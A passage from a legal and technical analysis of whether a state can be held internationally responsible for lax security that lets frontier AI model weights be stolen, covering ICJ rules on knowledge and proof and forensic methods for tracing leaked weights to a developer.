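Several states accept constructive knowledge with reservations. Ireland says constructive knowledge is "capable of satisfying" the requirement if it can be ascertained "to an appropriate level", but adds that states lack a shared understanding of the standard for it. Sweden accepts it "in principle" but warns that private hackers are difficult to detect. The African Union would also allow for a state's limited means when judging what the state should have known.

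Norway gives the clearest explanation, which is that a state should have known about an operation if the state would have become aware of it "in the normal course of events". That is more likely if the hackers used well-known, easily detected malware than if they used something sophisticated and new. This test favours the respondent when the state had to know about a theft under way, since the people most likely to steal a frontier model are also the best at hiding. The test is less of an obstacle for the claimant if the state only had to know about a weakness, because an inspector can find an unprotected server before any hacker arrives.

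The states outside this group vary in how unfavorable their positions are to a claimant. Canada would not expect a state with limited technical capabilities to respond to something it failed to detect, but this leaves open what Canada would expect of a technically advanced state. The United States denies a general duty but believes that a state must take reasonable steps once it is notified of harmful activity coming from its territory. A warning from the claimant is therefore especially valuable in a claim against the United States.

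Like the *Corfu Channel* rule, these statements fit model weights poorly, because they are mostly about hackers who operate *from* or through a state's territory. Ireland recognises a duty to act on an "identifiable risk", but its example is a risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to do harm. That could cover a disloyal employee who plans to sell the weights, but not obviously a foreign intelligence service or a merely careless company.

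### The reward for not looking

Suppose two governments each host an AI developer with the same security weakness. One sends inspectors, who find the weakness and give the company six months to fix it, while the other never inspects. In the third month, thieves steal both companies' model weights. If only actual knowledge counts, the government that inspected may have to defend itself in court, and the one that did nothing is safe from such a claim.

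ORF sees a similar problem with cyber monitoring in general, because the more a state monitors, the more likely it is to be liable when it fails to prevent harm.

It is unclear how much this would influence governments. They have strong reasons of their own to keep foreign spies away from their AI companies, and the inspecting government may be able to show that six months was a reasonable deadline. But a ministry's lawyers might well advise it not to collect detailed security reports that it doesn't have the staff to act on.

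Constructive knowledge is the obvious solution because it would expose both governments to a claim, but a court can't decide what a state should have known without deciding what it should have checked. Austria, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Ireland and Norway accept constructive knowledge but deny that a state must monitor everything. If a government has no duty to look, the claimant can blame it only for missing what would have reached it anyway, such as a report the company had to file or a newspaper story.

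A claimant could instead accuse the government of wilful blindness. Many legal systems treat people as knowing a fact if they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. For example, a minister who suspected that security was failing might cancel an inspection because its findings could be used in court. Even a state that accepts only actual knowledge as the standard might find it hard to defend that minister, because the minister did suspect the failure.

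The motive is hard to prove because it may never have been written down, and any record of it is likely to be secret. Most governments that fail to inspect AI companies probably have other reasons, such as a lack of experts or a fear of slowing the industry down. Failing to inspect for those reasons may be negligent, but it is not wilful blindness. After *Osman*, a claimant relying on human rights law would not need to prove wilful blindness.

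The more promising reply is that a state must have some minimum ability to find things out. Austria says that due diligence includes a basic level of government infrastructure and capacity. Coco and de Souza Dias agree, and think this is probably an obligation of result, so a state that lacks the minimum cannot excuse itself by saying it tried. A claimant who relied on this duty would not have to prove that the respondent knew about any particular weakness, because the failure would be that it had no way of learning about one.

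Costa Rica's examples of diligent behaviour include laws against cybercrime and a national computer emergency team. Rich countries with large AI industries generally have these already, so the claimant would have to argue that the minimum for a state with frontier developers also includes the power to demand security reports from them and staff who can understand the reports.

The International Court of Justice's 2025 climate opinion supports that argument. The court said that states need laws, administrative procedures and enforcement "necessary to regulate the activities in question", and must be vigilant enough to make the system work. Coco and de Souza Dias, writing in 2021 about the *Corfu Channel* rule, thought that a state needed the capacity to acquire knowledge but had no duty to seek it. On their view, a government might have to employ inspectors but not have to order inspections.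 It would have to order them if the court's reasoning extends to AI.

Some lawyers have suggested presuming that a state knows about operations that start from computers under its exclusive control, unless it proves otherwise. This would not help much here because the presumption, as Coco and de Souza Dias describe it, covers only non-commercial government systems, and most frontier AI developers are private companies.

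### Whose knowledge counts

A state knows things only through people, who may work for agencies that do not share information. The International Court of Justice treats it as well established that the conduct of any state organ is an act of the state. Regulators and intelligence services are both state organs. The rule is about conduct, but it would be strange to attribute to the state an agency's failure to act but not the knowledge that made the failure wrongful.

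If a regulator's inspectors report that a developer cannot protect its weights, the state should not be able to argue that no minister received the report. In *Osman*, the family relied partly on a remark that Paget-Lewis said he had made to a police constable, about being in danger of doing something "criminally insane". The judges gave the remark little weight because it did not point to the Osmans, not because only a constable had heard it.

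Intelligence services are a harder case because they often keep what they know from the rest of the government. The Srebrenica judgment offers some guidance. After the war, Serbia had a duty to help arrest Mladić. Its foreign minister reportedly said that the intelligence services knew where he was living but had not told the authorities who could order his arrest, because some members were still loyal to him. Serbia did not dispute the reports. The International Court of Justice mentioned them when it found that Serbia had failed to cooperate, and did not treat the services' silence as an excuse.

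After this judgment, a respondent would find it difficult to argue that its intelligence service's knowledge does not count at all. But the judgment does not quite establish that a state knows whatever its intelligence service knows. The Court was considering a duty to cooperate with a criminal tribunal, and it also thought that the Serbian authorities could have done more to find Mladić themselves.

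Knowledge is harder to prove when no single agency knows enough. The regulator may have read that a developer lets too many contractors into its network, and the intelligence service may have heard that hackers are recruiting contractors. Neither would see an urgent danger without the other's information. A court that requires actual knowledge might hesitate to combine the two, because nobody in the government had recognized the danger. A constructive knowledge standard fits this situation better, because the claimant can argue that the agencies should have shared their information.

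If only the company knew, the state did not have actual knowledge, because a private developer is not an organ of the state and its knowledge is not automatically the government's. The International Court of Justice said in its climate opinion that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private companies, so their conduct need not be attributed to it. By the same logic, the claimant does not have to attribute the company's knowledge to the state, and can instead use it as evidence of what the government would have learned if it had asked.

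That argument is strongest if the company would have answered honestly. If the company had a legal duty to report the weakness and lied to the regulator, the government has a much better defence, unless its inspectors could have discovered the truth with an ordinary check.

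## Who must prove the failure, and how surely

A court could accept that the respondent state owed a duty and should have known of the danger, but still reject the claim because the claimant had not shown that the state did too little. This is hard to prove because the claimant is alleging an omission by a foreign government whose files it cannot read.

### The party that alleges a fact must prove it

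The ICJ normally expects whoever relies on a fact to prove it. Shrivastava (2022), in *Error 404*, applies this rule to cyberattacks and concludes that the victim must prove the link between the attack and the state it accuses. A claim based on due diligence does not require proof of that link, but the claimant must prove that the respondent itself failed to exercise due diligence.

The rule also applies to the respondent. If the respondent says that its inspectors visited the developer in May, or that the developer lied to them, it has to prove that claim.

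In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina argued that Uruguay should have to prove that a pulp mill it had authorised on the river between the two countries was safe, because their treaty on the river took a precautionary approach. The ICJ held that this approach might affect how it read the treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. The Court added that a respondent should still cooperate by handing over evidence that could help to resolve the dispute.

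*Pulp Mills* is one of the closest precedents for a claim about lax regulation. The Court held that due diligence required Uruguay to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly, for instance by monitoring private companies. But it found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had failed to do so or that the mill had harmed the river, so any doubt about Uruguay's supervision counted against Argentina.

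Argentina did better with its procedural complaints. It proved that Uruguay had authorised the mills before giving the two countries' joint river commission the information the treaty required. That was mostly a question of dates and documents, whereas the quality of Uruguay's supervision was a matter of judgment.

### When only one side has the records

The ICJ made an exception in *Diallo*, also decided in 2010. Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman, had lived in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo for 32 years when the authorities detained him and then expelled him in 1996. Guinea sued on his behalf, complaining among other things that nobody had told him he could ask the Guinean consulate for help.

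The Court thought that a claimant generally should not have to prove that a public authority failed to give someone a procedural protection, because the authority can usually produce paperwork showing that it followed the procedure, if it did. Congo said that its officials had told Diallo about his rights orally. Guinea could hardly prove that this conversation never took place, but Congo offered no evidence that it had, and Congo lost on that point.

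The exception did not cover Guinea's allegation that Diallo had received death threats in detention, which the Court rejected for lack of evidence. The Court also warned that missing paperwork does not always mean that officials broke the rules, because some duties don't normally produce written records and records may disappear over time.

In *Croatia v. Serbia* (2015), each state accused the other of genocide during the wars of the 1990s, and the Court rejected both claims. Croatia wanted Serbia to explain events in areas Croatia said Serbia had controlled. The Court repeated what it had said in *Diallo* and *Pulp Mills* but refused to reverse the burden. Serbia did not have to prove a negative, such as the absence of killings that could amount to genocide.

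These cases can be reconciled because an office that follows a set procedure will usually have a record of it, while a government has no file that proves the absence of a massacre. An inspection of an AI company is more like the procedures in *Diallo*. But Congo owed Diallo specific protections under treaties, and the claimant state has no comparable right to have someone inspect a foreign company's servers. The respondent would therefore argue that the exception does not apply.

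The ICJ went further in its 2022 judgment on reparations in *Armed Activities*, a case that Congo brought against Uganda. In 2005 the Court had held Uganda responsible for, among other things, failing to prevent abuses by others in Ituri, a Congolese district that Ugandan troops occupied. In 2022 it required Uganda to prove that particular injuries in Ituri were *not* caused by this failure.

A claimant whose country was harmed by a stolen model would want to rely on this rule. Bosnia received no compensation over Srebrenica because it could not prove that a more diligent state would have prevented the harm, and the rule could solve that problem. But Uganda was an occupying power, with much stricter duties than a government has towards foreign countries when it regulates a local company. The court had also already found Uganda responsible. The rule would therefore not help a claimant prove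 that the respondent failed to supervise its developers, and it might not apply even after the claimant had proved that failure.

### Proving that oversight did not happen

"Oversight was inadequate" is too vague to benefit from *Diallo*. The claimant would do better to allege particular omissions, such as these:

- no law required the developer to protect its weights;
- no official inspected the developer in the two years before the theft;
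- the regulator received a report of a break-in and never followed it up.

The claimant can prove the first from the respondent's published laws. *Diallo* would help most with the second, because inspections normally leave a trail of appointments, reports and letters to the company. If the respondent says that it inspected but can't produce any of this, a court could reasonably conclude that it didn't. For the third, the claimant would first have to prove that the report reached the regulator. The court could then expect the regulator to have a record of any follow-up.

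Governments also supervise companies informally. An intelligence official might phone a developer's head of security every few weeks and never write anything down. The respondent could then rely on the Court's warning in *Diallo* that carrying out a duty does not always leave a written record. Alternatively, it might say that records exist but are secret, which raises the separate question of adverse inferences.

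The ICJ's judgment in *The Corfu Channel Case* gives the claimant some help. A state asked about an unlawful act on its territory cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. It may, "up to a certain point", have to "supply particulars of the use made by it of the means of information" it has. A government that can demand security reports from its AI companies could therefore be asked which reports it demanded and what it did with them.

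If the respondent does produce records, the dispute shifts from whether it acted to whether it did enough. *Pulp Mills* suggests that the claimant must prove the measures were inadequate. One short inspection report could therefore help a respondent a lot, even if the inspection was fairly superficial.

### Did Corfu Channel really leave the burden with Britain?

Quincy Wright objected in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1949 that the Court had in effect shifted the burden of proof to Albania. If he was right, a claimant today could expect a similar shift, whatever the official rule.

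In *The Corfu Channel Case*, Wright considers whether two presumptions could explain the outcome. If courts presume that a state knows what happens on its territory, Albania would have to prove that it was not negligent, and if they also presume that states do not commit wrongful acts, Britain would have to prove that Yugoslavia laid the mines. Wright recognises that the Court rejected the first presumption, but he thinks it reached much the same result by letting Britain prove Albania's knowledge with inferences that would not have been enough to prove complicity.

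The Court considered Britain's circumstantial evidence of complicity and found that the facts "lead to no firm conclusion". This suggests that the evidence failed because it was weak, not because it was circumstantial.

The way the Court investigated also suggests that Britain still had the burden. The naval experts' first report did not seem "entirely conclusive" to the judges, so they ordered the tests at Saranda. If Albania had needed to prove its ignorance, this uncertainty would have counted against Albania, and the judges could have ruled without the tests.

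Albania's need to explain itself was also different from a burden of proof. Just Security makes this distinction in an analysis of the genocide case against Myanmar. The claimant has a legal burden, so a court must reject its claim if its evidence is unpersuasive. The respondent has no such burden, and a court does not have to accept the claim merely because the respondent stays silent. The respondent has a tactical choice between offering an explanation and hoping that the claimant's evidence isn't good enough without one.

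In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), its latest major judgment on evidence, the International Court of Justice addressed Myanmar's lack of cooperation when discussing how much weight to give the evidence, and treated the burden of proof under a separate heading.

### How sure the ICJ has to be

The ICJ has no single standard of proof. Shrivastava cites the lawyer Rajput, who finds that the Court has varied its demands with the claim, sometimes asking only for a preponderance of probabilities and sometimes for fully conclusive evidence. The main formulas relevant to a claim about model weights are these:

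| Judgment | What the claimant alleged | How sure the Court had to be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Albania colluded in the minelaying | Very sure, because the charge was of "exceptional gravity" | Not proved |
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | Albania knew about the minelaying | "No room for reasonable doubt" | Proved |
| Srebrenica (2007) | Serbia was responsible for committing genocide | "Fully conclusive" evidence | Not proved |
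| Srebrenica (2007) | Serbia failed to prevent genocide | A "high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" | Proved |
| *Armed Activities* (2022) | Uganda owed compensation for particular damage | Less sure than when deciding on responsibility | Partly proved |
| *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) | Myanmar committed genocide | "Fully conclusive" evidence | Proved |

The two formulas in the Srebrenica judgment are the most useful for a claimant. The Court considered one massacre and one respondent, yet it worded the standard differently for failure to prevent. It did not say whether this second standard was lower, or by how much. But it dropped the words "fully conclusive" and tied the required certainty to the seriousness of the allegation, which suggests that a less serious allegation needs less proof.

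*Armed Activities* shows that the Court relaxes its demands for proof even further when it decides compensation. Much of the evidence had disappeared since the war, so the Court accepted estimates. It thought that Uganda owed reparation for between 10,000 and 15,000 deaths, and awarded Congo a total of $325 million. Congo had asked for more than $11 billion. A country hit by a large cyberattack could probably estimate its losses in a similar way, but it would first have to prove to a higher standard that the respondent was responsible.

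### What the Myanmar judgment changes

On November 19, 2026, the ICJ held a state directly responsible for committing genocide for the first time, as Trapp notes in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026). In May, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) had described the Court's rules of evidence as designed to make such findings rare. The Court had found that only the massacre was genocide in the Srebrenica case, and it found no genocide in *Croatia v. Serbia*, according to Martin's *The Meaning of Genocide (Part I)* (2026).

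The Court reached this result without lowering the standard of proof. Marko Milanovic reports in *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that it again required "fully conclusive" evidence and repeated that the certainty needed depends on how serious the allegation is. Judge Charlesworth had invited her colleagues to change the Court's approach. In Milanovic's view, the Court's standard for genocide has in practice been indistinguishable from proof beyond a reasonable doubt, though the Court avoids that phrase because of its association with criminal trials.

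The Court also kept its strict rule that, when the evidence is circumstantial, genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the facts. The judges split nine to six over whether the facts met this test. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, the dissenters accepted that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought the forces might instead have intended to drive the Rohingya out or punish them collectively. Milanovic thinks the majority assessed the evidence substantially more flexibly than the Court had in earlier cases, and sees some truth in the dissenters' complaint that the majority had weakened the strict test in practice.

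Fifteen judges applied nearly identically worded standards to the same evidence and came to different results, so a claimant has reason not to spend too much effort on the exact wording of the standard.

The judgment also clarified that a state can have more than one intention. Klamberg (2026) explains in *The Only Reasonable Inference* that an aim such as forced displacement does not rule out genocide, because the same people can intend both. The same reasoning might apply to knowledge. A government may have chosen not to intervene because it wanted a developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals, but that motive is not evidence that the government was unaware of the developer's poor security.

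Myanmar also lost on failure to prevent because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined the attacks. In the first part of his EJIL: Talk! analysis, Milanovic describes the duty to prevent as the one area where the Court clearly departed from its earlier case law. Lawyers who rely on the Srebrenica judgment for that duty now have to read it alongside the Myanmar judgment.

### How serious is an accusation of lax regulation?

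If a more serious allegation requires more certain proof, the claimant will want to make its allegation seem less serious. Its government would have to do this in court while telling its own public that the respondent's negligence had caused a catastrophe.

A claimant could argue that regulating a company badly is much less serious than committing an atrocity or sponsoring hackers. Governments often fail to enforce safety rules, usually without being suspected of malice. On this view, the natural comparison is *Pulp Mills*.

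The respondent would point out that if an attack with a stolen model shut down hospitals and people died, a judgment against the respondent would effectively blame it for those deaths. Judges might hesitate to do that on evidence that made negligence only somewhat more likely than not.

*Corfu Channel* mostly supports the claimant on this question. The explosions killed 44 people whether Albania had colluded in laying the mines or had only known about them, but the Court used the words "exceptional gravity" only about collusion. This suggests that seriousness depends mainly on what the state did. But the Court also required the inferences about Albania's knowledge to leave no room for reasonable doubt. That is a high standard, and it was applied to the kind of claim that many claimants in a case about model weights would make, that the state knew of a danger and did not act.

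The standard of proof therefore depends largely on how the claimant frames its case. An allegation that ministers knew about a flaw in a developer's security and ignored it is close to the allegation against Albania, and a court would probably want very strong evidence. An allegation that the regulator should have carried out a routine check is less serious. Even then, showing a bare 51 per cent probability may not be enough, since the Court looked for conclusive evidence of a lack of diligence in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute about river pollution.

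The claimant can make both allegations, with the milder one as a fallback, much as Britain argued in the alternative in 1949.

None of this applies when a government makes its accusation outside court. In a 2021 statement that Shrivastava describes, the United States argued that courts' standards of proof do not bind a state that decides for itself who was behind a cyberattack. A claimant could therefore accuse the respondent publicly on evidence that would not satisfy the ICJ.

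### An illustration: four facts, each 90 per cent likely

A claimant usually has to prove several facts, and a small doubt about each can add up to a large doubt about the whole claim. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose the claimant must prove that the weights leaked, that they came from a particular developer, that an official had read a report about the developer's poor security, and that the official did nothing. The judges think each fact is 90 per cent likely. If the facts are independent, so that the truth of one does not affect the chances of the others, the probability that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent.

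Facts in a real case are rarely independent, and the answer depends on how they are connected:

| Connection between the facts | Chance that all four are true |
|---|---|
| No two of them can be false together | 60% |
| All four are independent | 66% |
| The two facts about the official are true or false together, and the rest are independent | 73% |
| Once the first is true, each further fact is 97% likely if those before it are true | 82% |
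| All four are true or false together | 90% |

The third row could describe a case in which one leaked memo, if genuine, proves both that the official read the report and that the official filed it away. Because both facts depend on the memo being genuine, the claimant has three separate ways to be wrong rather than four.

Proving one fact can also make another harder to prove. An official who has read an alarming report is less likely to do nothing than one who has not. Strong evidence that the official read it may therefore make the judges less willing to believe that no action followed, unless the claimant has separate evidence of inaction.

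The judges would need to be more than 97 per cent sure of each of the four independent facts to be 90 per cent sure of all four. If the standard is more likely than not, four independent facts that are each 60 per cent likely would each meet it, although the chance that all four are true is only 13 per cent. Legal scholars call this the conjunction paradox.

Courts nevertheless tend to assess facts one by one. In the Myanmar case, for example, the ICJ found that one of the four kinds of genocidal act that The Gambia alleged had not been conclusively proved, and it voted separately on prevention, incitement, punishment and legislation.

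There are good reasons for this. Judges rarely have numbers to multiply, and they are even less able to measure how closely the facts are connected. The losing party also deserves to know which fact decided the case. The result of the multiplication depends partly on how finely a lawyer divides the story. A respondent could make almost any claim look improbable by splitting a fact such as "the weights leaked" into ten smaller steps, each slightly doubtful.

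With this method, a judge who has accepted each fact separately may not notice how doubtful the whole account is. A careful respondent would ask the court to consider, at the end, whether it believes all the facts together.

A claimant is in a much better position when it has several pieces of evidence for the *same* fact. The Court relied on this kind of support in *Corfu Channel*, where it thought that Albania's conduct and the view from the coast corroborated each other. Suppose the judges initially think it equally likely that the respondent did or did not know of the weakness. They then hear a witness whose evidence is four times as likely if the respondent knew than if it did not. That raises the probability of knowledge to 80 per cent. A second witness, equally good and fully independent, raises it to 94 per cent. But if the second witness is only repeating what the first one told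 him, the probability stays at 80 per cent.

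## Technical proof that leaked weights came from a particular developer

Suppose investigators seize a server that attackers used and find a large AI model on it. To prove that the weights leaked from a company in the respondent state, the claimant has to show that the model is a copy of the company's model or was derived from it. Researchers have built good tests for this, mostly to settle plagiarism disputes between companies that publish their weights.

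### Copying and distillation

The respondent's most plausible alternative explanation would be distillation, training a model on another model's answers. The respondent could cite a United States advisory about the practice. Anyone with a customer account can collect the answers, and the resulting model may behave much like the original. If the model was made this way, the original weights never left the developer's servers, and a claim about failing to secure them would not succeed.

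The weights can usually show whether a model was copied or distilled, meaning trained on another model's outputs. Training starts from random numbers, and traces of them remain in the finished weights. A copy inherits these traces, but a distilled model that started from its own random numbers does not. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts two models as independent if they had separate random starts, even if one learned from the other's answers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that different random starts leave different fingerprints even after training on identical data in the same order.

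A model can be called a "distilled" version of another without containing any of its weights. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training a Qwen model, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published, on answers from DeepSeek's own R1. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.98 for the distilled model's similarity to Qwen, while unrelated models score at most 0.23. The test detects Alibaba's weights because they are in the model, but it cannot detect R1, which only supplied answers.

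### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test compares the two sets of weights position by position and scores their similarity, with unrelated models scoring close to 0 and identical ones scoring 1. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that a compressed copy of the open model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

A thief can defeat this test with almost no effort. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so the thief can renumber them and move their connections to match, and the model will still give exactly the same answers. *FNF* (2026) lists renumbering and rescaling as effective ways to disguise a model from direct comparison.

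### Tests that give a p-value

Zhu and colleagues built a statistical test on the same fact about ordering. In a copy, the five-hundredth unit of a layer should still resemble the original's five-hundredth unit more than any other, which would happen only by chance in an independently trained model. The test shuffles the original's units 99 times and measures how closely each shuffled version matches the suspect model. If the true order matches more closely than all 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01, meaning that an unrelated model would produce this result about one time in a hundred.

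A quicker version matches each unit with its closest counterpart and checks whether the matches are still in order. Zhu and colleagues ran it on all 210 pairs of 21 open models. The 69 pairs of related models all had p-values at or below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could handle. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

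This test needs both sets of weights, and renumbering defeats it too. The paper's more robust version uses two matrices that feed the same units. A thief who renumbers one must renumber the other in the same way or the model stops working, so the test works out the renumbering from each matrix and checks whether the two agree. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch, but its results are not exact p-values.

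A court should set the significance threshold well below the 5 per cent common in science. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models independently on the same data, one of the four checks using the more robust test gave a p-value of 0.027. Such values occasionally occur by chance. Related pairs give p-values hundreds of orders of magnitude lower, so a strict threshold makes the claimant's case only slightly harder to prove.

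Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the numbers that represent each word in the two models. Their method made no errors on a public benchmark. They then tried to hide a small Qwen model by giving it a new vocabulary and training it further. After 1.6 billion tokens of training the match was not significant, but by 3.3 billion the p-value was 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. So this disguise works for a while, at least against a test that looks only at the word representations. Adding random noise was less effective, because it ruined the model long before it hid the match. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might still escape detection.

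P-values this small make coincidence an implausible explanation, but the two models may be related innocently. Zhu and colleagues found that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2. Anyone who had compared it only with Llama 2 might have suspected a leak at Meta, which had published those weights. The test also can't show whether one model was derived from the other or both from a third. If the developer had built its model on a public one, other models built on the same public model would match it as well, so the claimant should test the public models too.

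### Fingerprints that survive further training

A fingerprint is a compact summary of a model, meant to survive changes to the model such as further training and compression. Some methods compute it from the weights alone. Others record the model's internal activity as it processes a set of test inputs, so the examiner must be able to run the model and observe that activity.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods on models from seven open families, treating any score of 0.5 or more as a match:

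| Method | What it compares | Related pairs recognised | Unrelated pairs cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | The weights, directly | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Combinations of weights that renumbering leaves unchanged | 93.9% | 100% |
| REEF | Internal activity at one layer | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal responses to chosen concepts | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Shifts in attention between paired prompts | 100% | 28.6% |
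| TrFP | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

TrFP is the team's own method, so its perfect score needs independent confirmation. It matters more to a court that REEF, a well-known method, matched every unrelated pair. Models that learn from similar data develop similar internal activity, and REEF's usual similarity measure exaggerates that similarity. With 200 test inputs, the measure gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976.

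The strength of a match between two models as evidence depends heavily on the similarity threshold used to call them related. Zhang and Goldstein report that REEF recognises 63 per cent of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly matches only 1 per cent of unrelated ones, which is mediocre but still useful. Judges can learn almost nothing from an expert's reported similarity of 0.8 unless the expert also says how unrelated models score.

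Bin Adil and Aamir designed their tool to avoid false accusations, and it produced none in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. Even if those comparisons were independent, the result would be compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3 per cent. At most, the tool reports that the weights are "statistically consistent" with derivation from a given model. Bin Adil and Aamir also warn that published attacks have defeated fingerprints that researchers had thought robust, and they do not claim that their tool would catch a thief who can afford to retrain the model on a large scale.

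### Judging a model by its answers

Often the claimant will not have the suspect's weights. It may only be able to query the model, or may only have logs of the model's output during the attack.

Unusual knowledge shared by two models can reveal that one is a copy of the other. Zhang and Goldstein describe how investigators linked Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM by asking about rare inscriptions on ancient oracle bones. But they note that unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to open-ended questions, and they report no error rates for tests of this kind. When Zhu and colleagues compared models' predictions of the next word, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of two independently trained models than to those of CodeLlama, which was derived from Llama 2.

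Another approach identifies a model by how it refuses requests. According to *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), this fingerprint survives further training and merging with other models, but is vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training. Someone who steals a model to attack a country would probably break its safety training first.

A developer can also plant a secret in advance by training the model to complete a random string that nobody else knows. An examiner then types the beginning of the string and checks whether the suspect model finishes it. This works through an ordinary interface, but *AttnDiff* (2026) points out that it can't help if the theft happened before the developer planted the secret. Further training may also remove the secret.

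Ordinary similarities between two models' answers could justify a demand for the weights, but I doubt they could prove theft, because distillation also produces such similarities.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

On June 30, 2025, Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper accusing Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Alibaba had published Qwen's weights, so the accusation was of plagiarism, not theft.

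*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely the weights vary within four attention matrices in every layer, which gives four curves for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. The correlations for most other pairs of models were between 0.3 and 0.7, though some within the Qwen family reached 0.9.

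Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The accusers had also found Alibaba copyright notices in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that using open-source code with proper notices was normal practice (zhangxinyue, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, 2025). This is reasonable, because code for running a model can be copied without its weights. A former employee separately claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

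Critics objected that the spread of the weights was too crude a measure, and later work has partly supported them. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found in *Who Built This Model?* that the statistic gives overlapping scores to independent models and to models of different sizes from the same series, which share a design and a training recipe. However, on the benchmark that Zhang and Goldstein used, it recognised 99 per cent of related pairs with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. The score of 0.927 was therefore a good reason to investigate, but weaker evidence than the p-values from the better tests.

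The dispute settled very little. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could repeat the calculations. A February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still listed Pangu among models of unclear origin. This was an easy case in one respect, because anybody could download both models.

### Who holds the original

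With a frontier model, the claimant might have the suspect's weights but would not have the original's. The developer has them, and the respondent state may be able to get them or to stop the developer from sharing them. What the claimant needs depends on the test:

| Test | Needed from the suspect | Needed from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison or p-value test | The weights | The weights |
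| Stored fingerprint | The weights, and for some methods the means to run them | A small file computed from the original |
| Planted secret | Answers to chosen questions | The secret |
| Comparison of answers | Answers to chosen questions | Answers from its ordinary service |

A developer will not send its weights to a foreign government, because they are its most valuable file. But it could let court-appointed experts compare them with the leaked copy on its own premises and take away only the result. The naval experts in *Corfu Channel* similarly went to Saranda to examine the site themselves. The experts would have to check that the developer had given them the right weights, for instance by confirming that these reproduce the answers of the company's public service.

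A stored fingerprint would be easier to share. The one designed by Tang and colleagues takes up less than 0.3 megabytes, far too little to rebuild a model from. A developer could deposit a fingerprint with a neutral body whenever it finished a model, before anyone had a reason to cheat. But the claimant can't make the developer do this, and a developer that expects to be blamed for a theft may prefer not to know about it.

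The respondent may also ask where the claimant got its copy. A match proves that the copy came from the developer, but not that it was ever on the attackers' server. A claimant whose own spies had stolen the weights would get the same match.

### Matching serial numbers in Oil Platforms

The International Court of Justice considered similar physical evidence in *Oil Platforms* (2003). In April 1988 an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*, struck a mine in the Persian Gulf, and the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms in response. Iran sued, and to justify the attack as self-defence, the United States had to show that Iran was responsible for the mine.

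Its main evidence was other moored mines from the same area, with serial numbers that matched Iranian mines, including some found aboard the *Iran Ajr*, an Iranian ship that American forces had caught the year before. The Court called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran and Iraq were both laying mines at the time, so proof that Iran had laid other mines did not establish that it had laid this one.

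A claimant could have stronger evidence of the weights' origin than the United States had of the mine's. Experts would examine the suspect model itself, whereas the serial numbers were on neighbouring mines. The claimant also doesn't have to prove who stole the weights, while the United States had to prove who laid the mine.

The comparison is less favourable to the claimant on the question of harm. Attackers may have several models, including free ones, just as the Gulf had mines from two countries, so finding stolen weights on their server does not prove that they used those weights to shut down a hospital. The claimant would want server logs showing which model produced the attack code, and when.

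### Linking the break-in to the attack

Investigators can sometimes connect separate intrusions through the accounts, machines and code that hackers reuse. The best public example is the United States' 2018 criminal complaint against Park Jin Hyok, an alleged North Korean hacker. A 172-page FBI affidavit tied him to the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the theft of about $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the 2017 WannaCry attack, which infected computers in 150 countries. Mikanagi and Mačák's *Attribution of Cyber Operations* analyses the complaint in detail.

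The affidavit had no specific evidence about the email accounts or internet addresses behind the main WannaCry attack. The FBI instead argued that the attack's code closely resembled earlier versions of WannaCry, and then traced those versions. Someone had used the same Saudi internet address in connection with an earlier version and to create an email account. That account sent test messages to another account involved in the bank theft. Each link is circumstantial, but they are unlikely to all point to the same group by coincidence.

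The links to the North Korean government were weaker. Park worked for a company that the FBI called a front, and its staff in China passed most of their pay to the state. A government representative had used one of the hackers' email accounts for official business. Mikanagi and Mačák think that the public evidence is far from enough to show that North Korea controlled the operations.

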